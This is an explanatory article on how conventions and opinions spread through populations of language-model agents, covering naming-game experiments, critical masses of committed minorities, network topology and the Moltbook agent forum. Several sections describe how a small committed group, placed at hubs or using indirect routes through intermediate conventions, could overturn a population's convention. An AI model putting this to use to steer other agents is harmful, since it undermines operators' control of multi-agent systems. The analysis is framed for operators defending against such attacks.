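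The formula ignores the content of the messages, which El and colleagues consider its main limitation. It also overestimates how often individual agents change their minds. It predicts how common each kind of group outcome is to within about three to five percentage points on average, but it does not reliably predict the outcome of a particular group. This is partly unavoidable, because even identical groups often ended differently.

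El and colleagues also report a critical temperature above which opinions become disordered, and they place all their groups below it. They found this temperature by adding artificial randomness to the fitted formula and running it for 500 steps, so it is a property of the formula. Only experiments with the agents themselves could show whether they have the same transition.

### Can tests of one agent forecast a population?

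In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says all the models tested followed the same law "with just one number changing". This is nearly right when the options are interchangeable and every agent sees all the others. If the agents lean towards one option, the forecast needs two numbers, and on a network it needs a separate curve for each degree and message.

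Better predictions of single agents don't always produce better forecasts of the group, because in a forecast over many rounds, errors in earlier rounds carry into later ones. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examined this with 9,455 of El and colleagues' groups. Adding the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, but the gain depended on the questions and networks tested.

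Small errors in forecasting individual agents guarantee little about the error for the group. Suppose a forecast gives each of 32 agents a 50% chance of holding an opinion in each of eight rounds, when the true chance is 57%. The standard bound that Itkin uses adds up the errors over all 256 decisions, and the total is so large that the bound allows any error in the group's average opinion. The actual error may be much smaller, but only a comparison with real groups can show whether it is.

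Observing the start of a real run can improve forecasts more than using a detailed model. In Itkin's test on 24 new statements, agents' past opinions improved forecasts for a Qwen model once three rounds were available. But a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds made better forecasts than a network model adjusted with the same data.

An operator can therefore forecast a population's behaviour by testing one agent if the test reproduces everything that affects the agent's decisions, the operator knows the network's degrees, and the population is not too close to a tipping point. Memory and the content of messages are the hardest to reproduce. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details to the measurement one at a time until the forecast matches a full simulation.

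The number of queries needed depends mainly on how many contacts the hubs have. At 200 queries per combination, a network whose best-connected agent has 18 contacts needs about 34,000 queries per message. Baumann and Starnini, whose hubs had up to 155 contacts, needed about two million. For a small team, running the whole group many times may take less computation, and it also captures memory and arguments. Such runs can't replace tests at the size of the planned deployment, because Quadir describes research in which groups with the same model and task reached opposite outcomes only because one was larger.

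## How a small fixed minority overturns a convention

A convention is a behaviour that agents follow because others do, such as using a particular file format or name for a shared folder. AI agents can form conventions without being told to. Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that agents in an experiment called Emergence World began calling independent reviewers "cold hands", and that others soon used the phrase without explaining it. Such a convention may be overturned by a committed minority, which is a group of agents that always promote the same alternative, perhaps because of an attacker, a faulty instruction or an outdated software version. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes the rest of the population switch.

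### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game. In its simplest version, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker says a name from its list, choosing at random if it has several and inventing one if it has none. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds the name to its list.

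In this short run, four agents need a name for a shared folder. The last four columns show each agent's list after the meeting.

| Meeting | Name spoken | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 speaks to 2 | log | log | log | – | – |
| 3 speaks to 4 | notes | log | log | notes | notes |
| 1 speaks to 3 | log | log | log | notes, log | notes |
| 3 speaks to 2 | log | log | log | log | notes |
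| 2 speaks to 4 | log | log | log | log | notes, log |
| 4 speaks to 1 | log | log | log | log | log |

In the fourth meeting, agent 3 could just as easily have said "notes". Agent 2 would then have held both names, and the agents might have settled on "notes".

Now suppose agent 4 is committed to "notes". The other three can never settle on "log" for good, because agent 4 keeps reintroducing "notes". But if they all come to use "notes", nothing brings "log" back. So in this game, even one committed agent eventually converts the others. The size of the committed minority determines whether this happens quickly or takes too long to matter in practice.

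### From 10% in theory to 25% among people

In 2011, Jierui Xie, Sameet Sreenivasan and colleagues calculated the critical mass for two competing names in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. Let p be the share of agents committed to the new name. Among the others, let a be the share of the population holding only the new name, b the share holding only the old one, and c the share holding both. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the rules of the game lead to

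da/dt = −ab + c² + ac + (3/2)pc

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc − pb.

The ab terms represent meetings between agents that hold different names, after which the hearer holds both. The c² terms represent meetings between two agents that hold both names and settle on one. The ac and bc terms represent agents with both names dropping one after hearing the other. The last term in each equation represents the effect of committed agents, which give agents that hold only the old name a second one and lead agents with both names to drop the old one.

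Setting both rates of change to zero gives the steady states. With 5% of agents committed, about 89% of the population still holds only the old name. As the committed fraction p approaches 9.8%, the share holding only the old name falls to about 65%. Beyond that point, no steady state with the old name exists and the whole population switches, so the transition is discontinuous. Xie and Sreenivasan's team showed that below the threshold, the time to switch grows exponentially with the number of agents, while above it the time grows only logarithmically.

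Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a face to name. Pairs earned money if their names matched, and people saw their partner's choice but not those of the rest of the group. Once a group had agreed on a name, participants working for the researchers kept using a different one. These minorities generally failed to change the group's name for the face when they made up less than about 25% of the group, and succeeded at or above that size.

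Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and there is little reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point. The critical mass may also differ when agents meet in groups instead of pairs, which the next section discusses.

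Memory is one likely reason why people needed a larger minority than the simplest theory predicts. In the basic game, one successful meeting is enough to erase a name. Suppose instead that each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last M partners used, with M odd. If u is the share of all agents using the new name, and g(u) is the chance that most of M random partners used it, then

u = p + (1 − p)·g(u).

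For M = 3, g(u) is 3u² − 2u³, and a solution with few users of the new name exists only while p is at most 1/9, or 11%. The same calculation gives a critical mass of about 16.5% for M = 5 and 24% for M = 11. With M = 1, any committed minority wins, and with very long memories the critical mass approaches 50%. The figure for M = 11 is close to the human result, but that may be a coincidence. The calculation shows that the critical mass depends heavily on how many past meetings an agent takes into account.

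### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a version of the game with language models. Two agents chose a letter at the same time, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each prompt listed the agent's last five meetings and its score over them, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters reached a shared convention with all four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached one.

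One letter could be more likely to win even when agents had no initial preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents that remembered a single meeting almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. With only two options, this meant copying the last partner. After the second meeting, one remembered sequence led agents to choose M 85% of the time, while the same sequence with the letters swapped led them to choose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences steer the whole population towards one option, which the researchers call the strong convention. They call the other option the weak convention.

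A model might recognise the game from its training data and reproduce the expected agreement. Such recall would not easily explain the collective bias, because all names are equivalent in the textbook game.

To measure the critical mass, Ashery and colleagues gave every ordinary agent a memory of five successful meetings with the same convention, then added agents committed to the alternative. The population settled into a mixture of conventions unless the committed minority exceeded the critical mass, in which case all the ordinary agents switched. Overturning a strong convention took a larger minority than overturning a weak one. Passaro, Flint and colleagues report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, so the 25% figure from human groups is a poor guide for agents.

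### Larger groups are more predictable

Group size also affects which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a method that makes very large populations practical to simulate. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the model's probabilities of choosing either word. A simulated agent then looks up the probabilities for its current memory instead of querying the model again. Simulations with these lookup tables, which the researchers call policies, closely reproduced runs with the models themselves.

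The researchers tested pairs of words associated with social stereotypes, such as "she" and "he". Interaction could create a preference where an agent had none, or strengthen or reverse one it already had. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Early luck can decide which word a small group adopts, but luck averages out in large groups, where the strong convention always wins if the population reaches agreement at all. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and word pair. A test with a few dozen agents can therefore suggest that an outcome is open when it would be almost certain in a large deployment.

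Flint and colleagues also used mean-field theory to check whether agreement on each word is stable in a very large population. Agreement on the strong word was stable in most cases. In some of these, agreement on the weak word was stable too. In the others, any small disturbance to agreement on the weak word would grow, so a tiny committed minority should be enough to overturn it.

### Sparse networks can change the winner

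In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed the same policies on networks of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 agents. They used four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs, and ran each condition 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest populations. The figures below are for 10,000 agents.

| Network | Links per agent | Mean degree |
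|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Uneven | From 4 to about 100, with clear hubs | 8.6 |
| Nearly even | At least 4, and rarely many more | 4.8 |
| Regular | Exactly 4 | 4 |

Each agent meets one contact at a time and chooses a word from its last five meetings, so its policy stays the same however many contacts it has. This avoids the problem Baumann and Starnini found, where adding contacts also changes how an agent responds.

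Three of the four models agreed more slowly on the regular network than on the complete one. QwQ took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long, depending on the word pair. The uneven and nearly even networks fell in between, but they differ in both density and the presence of hubs, so the ranking alone does not show which matters. In a better test, the researchers gave every agent the same number of links and then increased that number. With 16 links per agent, QwQ took at most 1.8 times as long as on the complete network for any word pair, and with 256 links the difference almost disappeared. Llama's results depended on the word pair, and for three pairs the whole ranking of networks was reversed.

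Network structure rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair where every run reached agreement, the same word usually won in all conditions. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs on the complete network with 1,000 agents and all runs in larger populations. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. With "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete network, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the regular one. The reversals became clearer as the populations grew, so they were not due to chance in small groups.

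In one case, network structure also determined whether agents agreed at all. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" always reached agreement on the regular and nearly even networks, but never did on the complete network at any of the four sizes. On the regular network, agreement took only 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000, where a round contains as many meetings as there are agents. On the uneven network, 7% of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, and no runs with larger populations did.

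### Reshuffling the neighbours

A sparse network limits how many contacts an agent has and makes it meet the same ones repeatedly. Passaro and colleagues separated these effects with a control that redraws all the links before each meeting but keeps each agent's number of links the same. Neighbours therefore cannot build up a shared history.

When neighbours were reshuffled, the Llama populations no longer agreed on "young" or "old" in any run, at any size, on either the regular or the nearly even network. Reshuffling does not always prevent agreement, since populations still reached it with another pair, "African" and "White". The result shows that agreement on "young" or "old" requires lasting relationships between neighbours, and that having few links is not enough.

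In the control, the regular network's links are constantly reshuffled, so each agent in effect meets random members of the whole population, as on the complete network. The mean-field equations for the two cases are identical. In large populations, differences between the original regular and complete networks, including the reversed winners, must therefore come from repeated meetings with the same neighbours.

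Lasting relationships are not always enough. Another Llama pair, "more" and "less", also failed to reach agreement on the complete network. The regular network helped in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with more.

More often, fixed neighbours delay agreement. On the uneven network, reshuffling the links made 31 of 42 combinations reach agreement faster and three slower. The median time fell by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Agents that keep meeting the same partners can agree locally on a word that differs from the one used elsewhere in the population. Baronchelli describes the same tendency in a 2015 experiment with people, where well-mixed groups reached one convention but local conventions could persist on more restrictive networks.

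### Committed hubs, random agents and agents at the edge

To find the critical mass on each network, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents with memories full of successful meetings that used the same word. They then looked for the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs. They placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random, or among the agents with the fewest links.

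On both networks with unequal degrees, a committed minority placed on hubs never had to be larger than one placed at random, and one placed at random never had to be larger than one placed on low-degree agents. The table gives the median size required across all models, word pairs and directions of change. It also gives the share of link ends that a committed group of that size would hold, calculated from the networks' degree distributions.

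| Network and measure | Hubs | Random agents | Low-degree agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven: share of agents | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Uneven: share of link ends | About 16% | 16% | About 17% |
| Nearly even: share of agents | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| Nearly even: share of link ends | About 13% | 13% | About 13% |

The share of link ends is almost the same for all three placements. In the simulations, each meeting uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 55 links takes part in about eleven times as many meetings as one with five. Committed hubs seem effective mainly because they have more meetings, and a meeting with a hub appears to count about as much as one with any other agent.

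This gives operators a more useful measure than the number of committed agents. Even six accounts in a population of 1,000 could be dangerous if they take part in a sixth of all conversations. Platforms might defend against this by limiting how many conversations each agent can have, which should remove most of the advantage of committed hubs. The agreement between the medians is only indirect evidence that this would work, because individual models and word pairs differ widely and the simulations did not include such a limit.

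### How much the critical mass varies

The critical mass also differs between networks when the committed agents are placed at random. The next table shows the median critical mass for the complete and regular networks. "Strong" and "weak" describe the convention that the committed agents are trying to overturn.

| Model | Strong, complete | Strong, regular | Weak, complete | Weak, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
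| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Phi-4 populations are much easier to overturn on the regular network than on the complete network. One likely reason is that some agents on the regular network have two or more committed neighbours by chance. If 12% of agents are committed, this is true of about 7% of agents with four links. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their meetings and may soon start using it, so their other neighbours hear it more often too. On the complete network, every agent initially hears the new word in only about 12% of its meetings.

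Llama is the main exception. Its strong conventions were harder to overturn on the regular network than on the complete one, and topology made no significant difference for its weak conventions. On the uneven and nearly even networks, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the weak convention in six of the nine pairs that could be compared. With "her" and "short", the established convention collapsed even without a committed minority. This would be expected if agreement on the weak word is unstable, as the mean-field theory predicts for many combinations.

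At the opposite extreme, QwQ populations needed at least 95% of agents to be committed to overturn the convention in one direction for three word pairs. On the complete network, replacing one word of the "young" and "old" pair required 99% of agents to be committed, while replacing the other required 0.3%. An operator who measured only one direction could therefore misjudge the population's stability by a factor of several hundred.

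The asymmetry also affects recovery. Once a population has switched, removing the committed agents leaves ordinary agents that remember only the new convention. If agreement on it is stable, they will keep using it, and the operator may need a committed group of their own to restore the old one. The size of group needed depends on the critical mass for switching back. De Marzo and colleagues found similar persistence when they removed stubborn agents from groups that had changed their opinion.

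### Memory and local conventions

The sparse networks in these simulations have very few triangles because their links are random. Real teams may be more clustered. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) studied clustered networks in much smaller populations. They placed 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks and let them choose among ten letters. Each agent had three links and remembered its last two, five or ten meetings. They ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs in total.

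Four of the networks had short paths and little clustering. The other four had longer paths, and often consisted of tight clusters joined by a few bridge agents. The researchers call the second group centralised, but its networks have no hubs because every agent has three links. The effect of memory differed between the two groups of networks.

| Memory | Settling time, short paths | Settling time, clustered | Final match rate, short paths | Final match rate, clustered |
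|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 meetings | 419 meetings | 926 meetings | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 meetings | 615 meetings | 190 meetings | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A network has settled when the number of letters in use has fallen to its final level, which can be more than one. When agents had a long memory, clustered networks settled quickly because different clusters stuck with different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and clustered networks kept more than the other kind.

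Bridge agents matched their partners less often than other agents in all eight networks, and the gap was larger with a memory of five or ten meetings than with two. These agents encounter different letters in different clusters, and a longer memory keeps more of those conflicting letters. An operator may therefore be able to use unusually low match rates to find the borders between local conventions.

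Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not add committed agents, so their results are not direct evidence about critical mass. But if a population has several local conventions, a minority could probably take over one cluster without affecting the rest, and an operator who looked only at the population average might miss the change.

The study also gives some support to the memory calculation above, because the letters an agent's partners had recently chosen predicted its next choice better than its own past payoffs did. In principle, longer memories should therefore make a convention harder to overturn as well as slower to form.

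To check whether the results depended on Gemini, the researchers gave 240 remembered histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94%. This agreement does not guarantee that populations of these models would behave alike, because small differences between agents can add up. In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency to choose between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

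### Older models, fixed policies and more than two options

The measured percentages should not be applied to current systems. The four models in the network simulations date from 2024 and early 2025, and they differ too much from one another to show a trend. Each population contained copies of only one model. The agents exchanged single words and gave no reasons, so a committed agent could persuade others only by repeating its word. A real attacker could also argue, claim authority or imitate other agents.

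Using policies instead of live queries is a smaller concern for this game, since Flint and colleagues checked the policies against direct runs. But the shortcut works only because the game is so simple. With ten options instead of two, each remembered meeting could have 100 outcomes instead of four, and a five-meeting memory could be in more than ten billion states.

Having only two options also rules out some attacks. Passaro and colleagues point to *Indirect tipping*, a 2026 paper by Flint, Aiello and others, which finds that a larger set of conventions opens indirect routes from one to another and changes how many committed agents an attack needs. As an invented example, suppose that replacing convention A with C requires 40% of agents to be committed, but replacing A with B takes 10% and replacing B with C takes 15%. A group of 15% could then promote B until the population switched, then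 promote C. An operator who had tested only the direct change from A to C would think the population safe from any group smaller than 40%.

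## Group discussion and dominance by a few agents

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs. Many real agents meet in larger groups, for instance in a conversation that a whole team reads, and a group can influence its members in ways that separate pairs cannot. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of accepting a proposal from each of two colleagues. If they approach it separately, it has a 19% chance of accepting at least once. If they back the proposal together in a shared conversation, it might accept 60% of the time. A list of links between pairs of agents cannot represent this group effect, because the links are the same in both cases.

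### An equation for pairs and groups

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018; journal version 2019) added groups of three to a model of simple contagion in *Simplicial models of social contagion*. An agent can adopt a behaviour from any linked agent, or from a group in which both other members have adopted it. Agents also drop the behaviour at a constant rate. Let x be the share of agents that have adopted it, and measure time in units of the average time an agent keeps it. In a well-mixed population,

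dx/dt = −x + λx(1 − x) + λ_Δx²(1 − x).

The term −x represents agents that drop the behaviour. The term with λ represents persuasion in pairs, and λ is the same quantity as the error reproduction factor. In the last term, x² is the probability that both other members of a group have adopted the behaviour. The number λ_Δ is larger when agents belong to more groups or when groups are more persuasive.

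For every agent that drops the behaviour, (1 − x)(λ + λ_Δx) agents take it up, so the behaviour spreads when this number is above 1. The table gives the number for λ = 0.75 and λ_Δ = 2.5.

| Share of adopters | New adopters for each one lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 35% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.90 |

When there are few adopters, the behaviour spreads almost entirely through pairs, which cannot sustain it because λ is below 1. Above 20%, adopters share groups often enough to compensate for the weak pairwise spread, and the behaviour grows until half the population has it. The population therefore has two stable outcomes, 0% and 50%, and the seed fraction determines which one it reaches.

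Suppose λ rises slowly while λ_Δ stays at 2.5 and almost no agents have adopted the behaviour. Adoption stays near zero until λ reaches 1, then jumps to 60%. If λ then falls again, the behaviour persists until λ drops below 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ, or about 0.66, where adoption collapses from 37% to zero. The jump occurs only if λ_Δ is above 1. Otherwise, adoption rises continuously from λ = 1, as it does with pairs alone.

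Iacopini and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 2,000 agents, and in simulations based on recorded face-to-face contacts at a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a school.

A jump does not prove that groups caused it, however, because the same x² term appears if an agent needs any two of its contacts to adopt first, whether or not they share a conversation. With a group effect, only pairs of contacts that share a group with the agent count. In the 2,000-agent simulations, each agent had about 20 contacts, which form 190 pairs, but it shared a group with only about six of those pairs. An operator could therefore change the group effect by opening or closing shared conversations, without changing who can contact whom.

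### Moltbook

The largest public record of AI agents in shared conversations comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and upvote there, and people are only supposed to watch. The platform reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but far fewer have ever posted.

A few accounts dominate the discussion. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) linked 22,021 agents by their comments and replies up to 4 February. The average agent had 19 links, the median agent had five, and the best-connected one had 16,879. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in the first twelve days. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one account has everything), was 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posting, so attention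 was much more concentrated than activity. Heavy-tailed activity is also common in human communities (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026), so it need not reflect anything special about language models.

Price and colleagues ranked Moltbook accounts by how much they comment and by how much attention they attract, and the two top-20 lists had no account in common. This matters for the finding that committed agents are most effective at hubs, because that finding assumed that a conversation with a hub influences both sides. A Moltbook account can have thousands of links because it comments widely, even if nobody responds.

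Most links run one way. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that agents returned 20% of links in the first three and a half days, and Li and colleagues found 13%. Price and colleagues found only 1%, but they counted only direct comments on posts, with at most 100 per post. Their sample also has about 7% as many posts as the one in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers the same period, and a sample that misses most posts will miss many returned links.

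### How many posts go unanswered?

In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues state that 93.5% of Moltbook posts receive no replies. The other datasets show a very different pattern.

| Source | Data up to | Posts | Comments | Posts without a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 5% |
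| Li and colleagues | 4 February | 122,438 | 496,921 | Under half |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 7% |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | 8 February | 290,251 | 1.84 million | 19% |
| Lu and colleagues | March | 2.36 million | 3.16 million | 93.5% |

Holtz also reports 93.5%, but as the share of comments that receive no reply, so Lu and colleagues may have confused comments with posts. Their data contain only 1.3 comments per post, so unanswered posts could have become more common after February. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia have nearly five comments per post in a larger dataset, which suggests that the smaller one is missing many comments.

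The correct figure still supports part of their argument. If agents comment on posts but rarely answer one another's comments, a thread with ten participants is more like nine separate exchanges with the post's author than a group discussion. However, commenters may read earlier comments before writing their own, and the public records do not show what an agent has read.

### What happens when the busiest accounts disappear

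Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, built a network of about 40,000 accounts from 1.54 million comments. When they treated links as two-way, 99.9% of accounts belonged to one component. When they took the direction of links into account, the largest group in which every account could reach every other contained only 33.5% of accounts. They then removed accounts and measured how much of the original component remained connected.

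| Accounts removed | At random | Most commented-on | Most active commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Randomly removing 20% of Moltbook's accounts disconnects very few of those that remain. The network is more sensitive to losing its most active commenters, but the damage grows gradually. With 5% of them gone, more than half of the network is still connected. Moltbook is not especially fragile compared with the Internet map described earlier, which broke up after losing about 3% of its best-connected nodes.

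The network's connectivity seems to result mostly from how active each account is. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the network with randomly rewired versions in which every account keeps its number of links, and finds that the giant component is about the same size in both.

It is also unclear whether losing these links would change what agents do. The median account in the fragility study wrote one comment, so many accounts are probably in the network only because a prolific commenter replied to one of their posts. One account wrote more than 120,000 comments, about 8% of the total. Removing it would delete many links, but agents could still read the same posts in their feeds. Comments are only a partial record of what each agent reads, so an operator who wants to know which agents can influence others needs records of the reading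 itself.

In AIhub's interview *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), co-author Francesco Bertolotti says the team next wants to learn whether the fragility persists as the platform grows or was only an early effect.

### Human operators and coordinated accounts

Some of the dominant accounts may not be independent agents. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million registered agents. A flaw in the platform also let people post as any agent.

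Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish Moltbook agents acting by themselves from those prompted by people. The software that runs most of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests human prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37% overall. The method is still rough, since an unreliable server could also make an autonomous agent post irregularly.

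Coordinated accounts distort the comment network even more directly. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened, and that their share of activity then fell to 0.5%. Holtz found that 34% of messages in the first days were exact copies of others.

Lu and colleagues flagged an active account as coordinated if it showed at least one of four signs, usually rapid bursts of posts or near-identical text. They flagged 66.1% of active accounts this way. The share falls to 37% if an account must show two signs, and only 32 accounts showed three. They found that 35.2% of the agents with profiles had a verified X account, which they take as a sign of a human operator, but a verified owner may still leave the agent to write its own posts.

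### Unequal groups on Moltbook

Lu and colleagues argue that Moltbook's threads are groups in name only. They treated an author and everyone who commented within the same hour as one group. Of 49,519 such groups, 97% had at least three members, and the average size was about ten. They then scored how equal the members were, based on the number of groups each one belonged to across the platform. For a group of k agents, where agent i belongs to dᵢ groups and the average within the group is d̄, the score is

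1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / [k(k − 1)d̄],

with the sum running over all pairs of members. If three agents belong to ten groups each, their score is 1. If one belongs to 28 groups and the others to one each, it is 0.1. The average was 0.41 on Moltbook, 0.52 on Reddit and 0.69 among people at a conference.

This score does not measure who dominates a discussion. An agent that is active elsewhere lowers the score of every thread it joins, even if it writes only one line there. A thread with ten equally active agents scores 1 even if they ignore one another. The scarcity of replies to comments is therefore better evidence that Moltbook lacks group discussion.

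Removing the flagged accounts reduced the average group from 9.93 members to 5.54, but also reduced the Gini coefficient of participation from 0.863 to 0.781. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinated accounts may have damaged real groups or may have created most of the apparent groups.

### A jump in simulated groups of three

Lu and colleagues tested whether structure causes a sudden shift by simulating 100 agents that could adopt a norm. In one condition, each agent met about three random partners per round and had a 5% chance of adopting the norm from each partner that held it. In another, each agent joined about four random groups of three per round and adopted the norm if both other members held it. A third condition used groups of five, where a majority could also persuade an agent, with 30% probability. They tried 13 starting shares of agents holding the norm and ran each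 combination of condition and starting share 20 times, for 500 rounds per run.

In groups of three, an average of 1.6% of agents ended up with the norm when the seed fraction was 5%, compared with 96.6% when it was 15%. At 10%, runs ended near either 0.8% or 96%, and none ended between 30% and 70%. The critical mass was about 10% for groups of three and 15% for groups of five.

These results match the two stable outcomes in the equation for groups, but the published rules do not fully explain them. In pairs, adoption settled at 91%, which implies that about 1.4% of adopters dropped the norm each round. At that rate, if five of 100 agents had adopted the norm, one would drop it about every 14 rounds. But among the 133 random groups of three in each round, an average of about 0.8 would contain two adopters and one other agent, who would then adopt the norm. The norm should therefore spread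 from a 5% seed. Agents in groups must have dropped it much faster, or followed some other rule that the paper does not describe.

### Is topology the limit on collective behaviour?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the structure of interactions, not the ability of the agents, limits collective behaviour, and they advise replacing broadcasting with group negotiation. In their own simulations, however, groups had a slight advantage only when the seed was large enough. From a 5% seed, the norm reached 91% of agents in pairs and almost none in groups, so their advice could prevent a new norm from spreading. The comparison also has the flaw mentioned in the first section, that the adoption rule changed along with the structure. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) stresses that the two have to be judged together.

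Their case that Moltbook is below a threshold relies on a formula that multiplies the equality score by measures of clustering, overlap between groups and unequal participation. The result is 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the conference. Replacing only Moltbook's equality score with the conference's raises Moltbook's result by 68%, but this is an almost automatic effect of multiplying by a larger number. When the researchers varied the formula's uncertain parameters, only 31% of combinations put the conference in the range with two stable outcomes and Moltbook outside it.

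They also compare a predicted critical mass of over 30% with Moltbook's supposed reply rate of 6.5%. Even if that rate were correct, the share of posts that receive replies is not the share of agents that hold a norm, so the comparison cannot show that the platform is below a tipping point.

The last part of their evidence comes from 22 language models. Agents discussed whether technical answers should always state a confidence level and use numbered points, in pairs, threes, fives, or groups that all contained the same hub agent. In each round, each agent wrote a reply and rated its support from 0 to 100. A final rating above 50 counted as adoption.

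Every model received the same equality score within each round of experiments because the researchers decided who joined each conversation and the score does not depend on what agents write. Agents that produced random text would have received the same score. Adoption, by contrast, ranged from about 0% for GLM-5 to about 100% for GPT-5.4 under identical conditions, so the choice of model had a very large effect on the collective outcome. Lu and colleagues respond that topology determines which outcomes are possible, not which one occurs, but their significance test across models compares equality scores instead of adoption.

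A better test would give the same agents the same messages in separate conversations and in one shared conversation, then compare how many adopt the norm in each case. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) describes how to check which adoption rule fits Moltbook. It tracks phrases of two to five words across posts and tests whether an agent's chance of using a phrase rises in proportion to its exposures, or faster or slower than that. A faster-than-proportional rise would suggest that agents reinforce one another, although agents built on the same model can also produce the same phrase without copying it.

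## How many links a working team of agents needs

Agents working on a task use their links to share evidence as well as opinions. When one agent tests an idea and finds it wrong, the others can drop every idea that depends on it. Links that spread errors in some settings can remove them in others, so a team can have too few links as well as too many.

### When test results stop wrong ideas from multiplying

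*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that look for a hidden solution. It calculates a critical communication degree, the number of other agents each agent must hear from so that the team eliminates wrong ideas faster than it creates new ones.

One task is a puzzle with eight settings, each with two possible values, which gives 16 possible parts. The solution consists of four of these parts. Agents build candidate solutions one part at a time. In each round, every agent tests one part, hears the results of d other agents, discards any candidate that contains a refuted part, and extends each remaining candidate in two ways. If agents discarded nothing, the number of wrong candidates would double each round.

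Let b be the number of extensions per candidate, m the number of tests per agent in each round, and q_t the chance that one result from another agent eliminates a given wrong candidate with t parts. The candidate survives the results of all d agents with probability (1 − mq_t)^d. Agents also eliminate some candidates with their own tests, but this matters little when there are many candidates. If the team holds A_t wrong candidates now, it next holds about

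A_{t+1} = b(1 − mq_t)^d · A_t.

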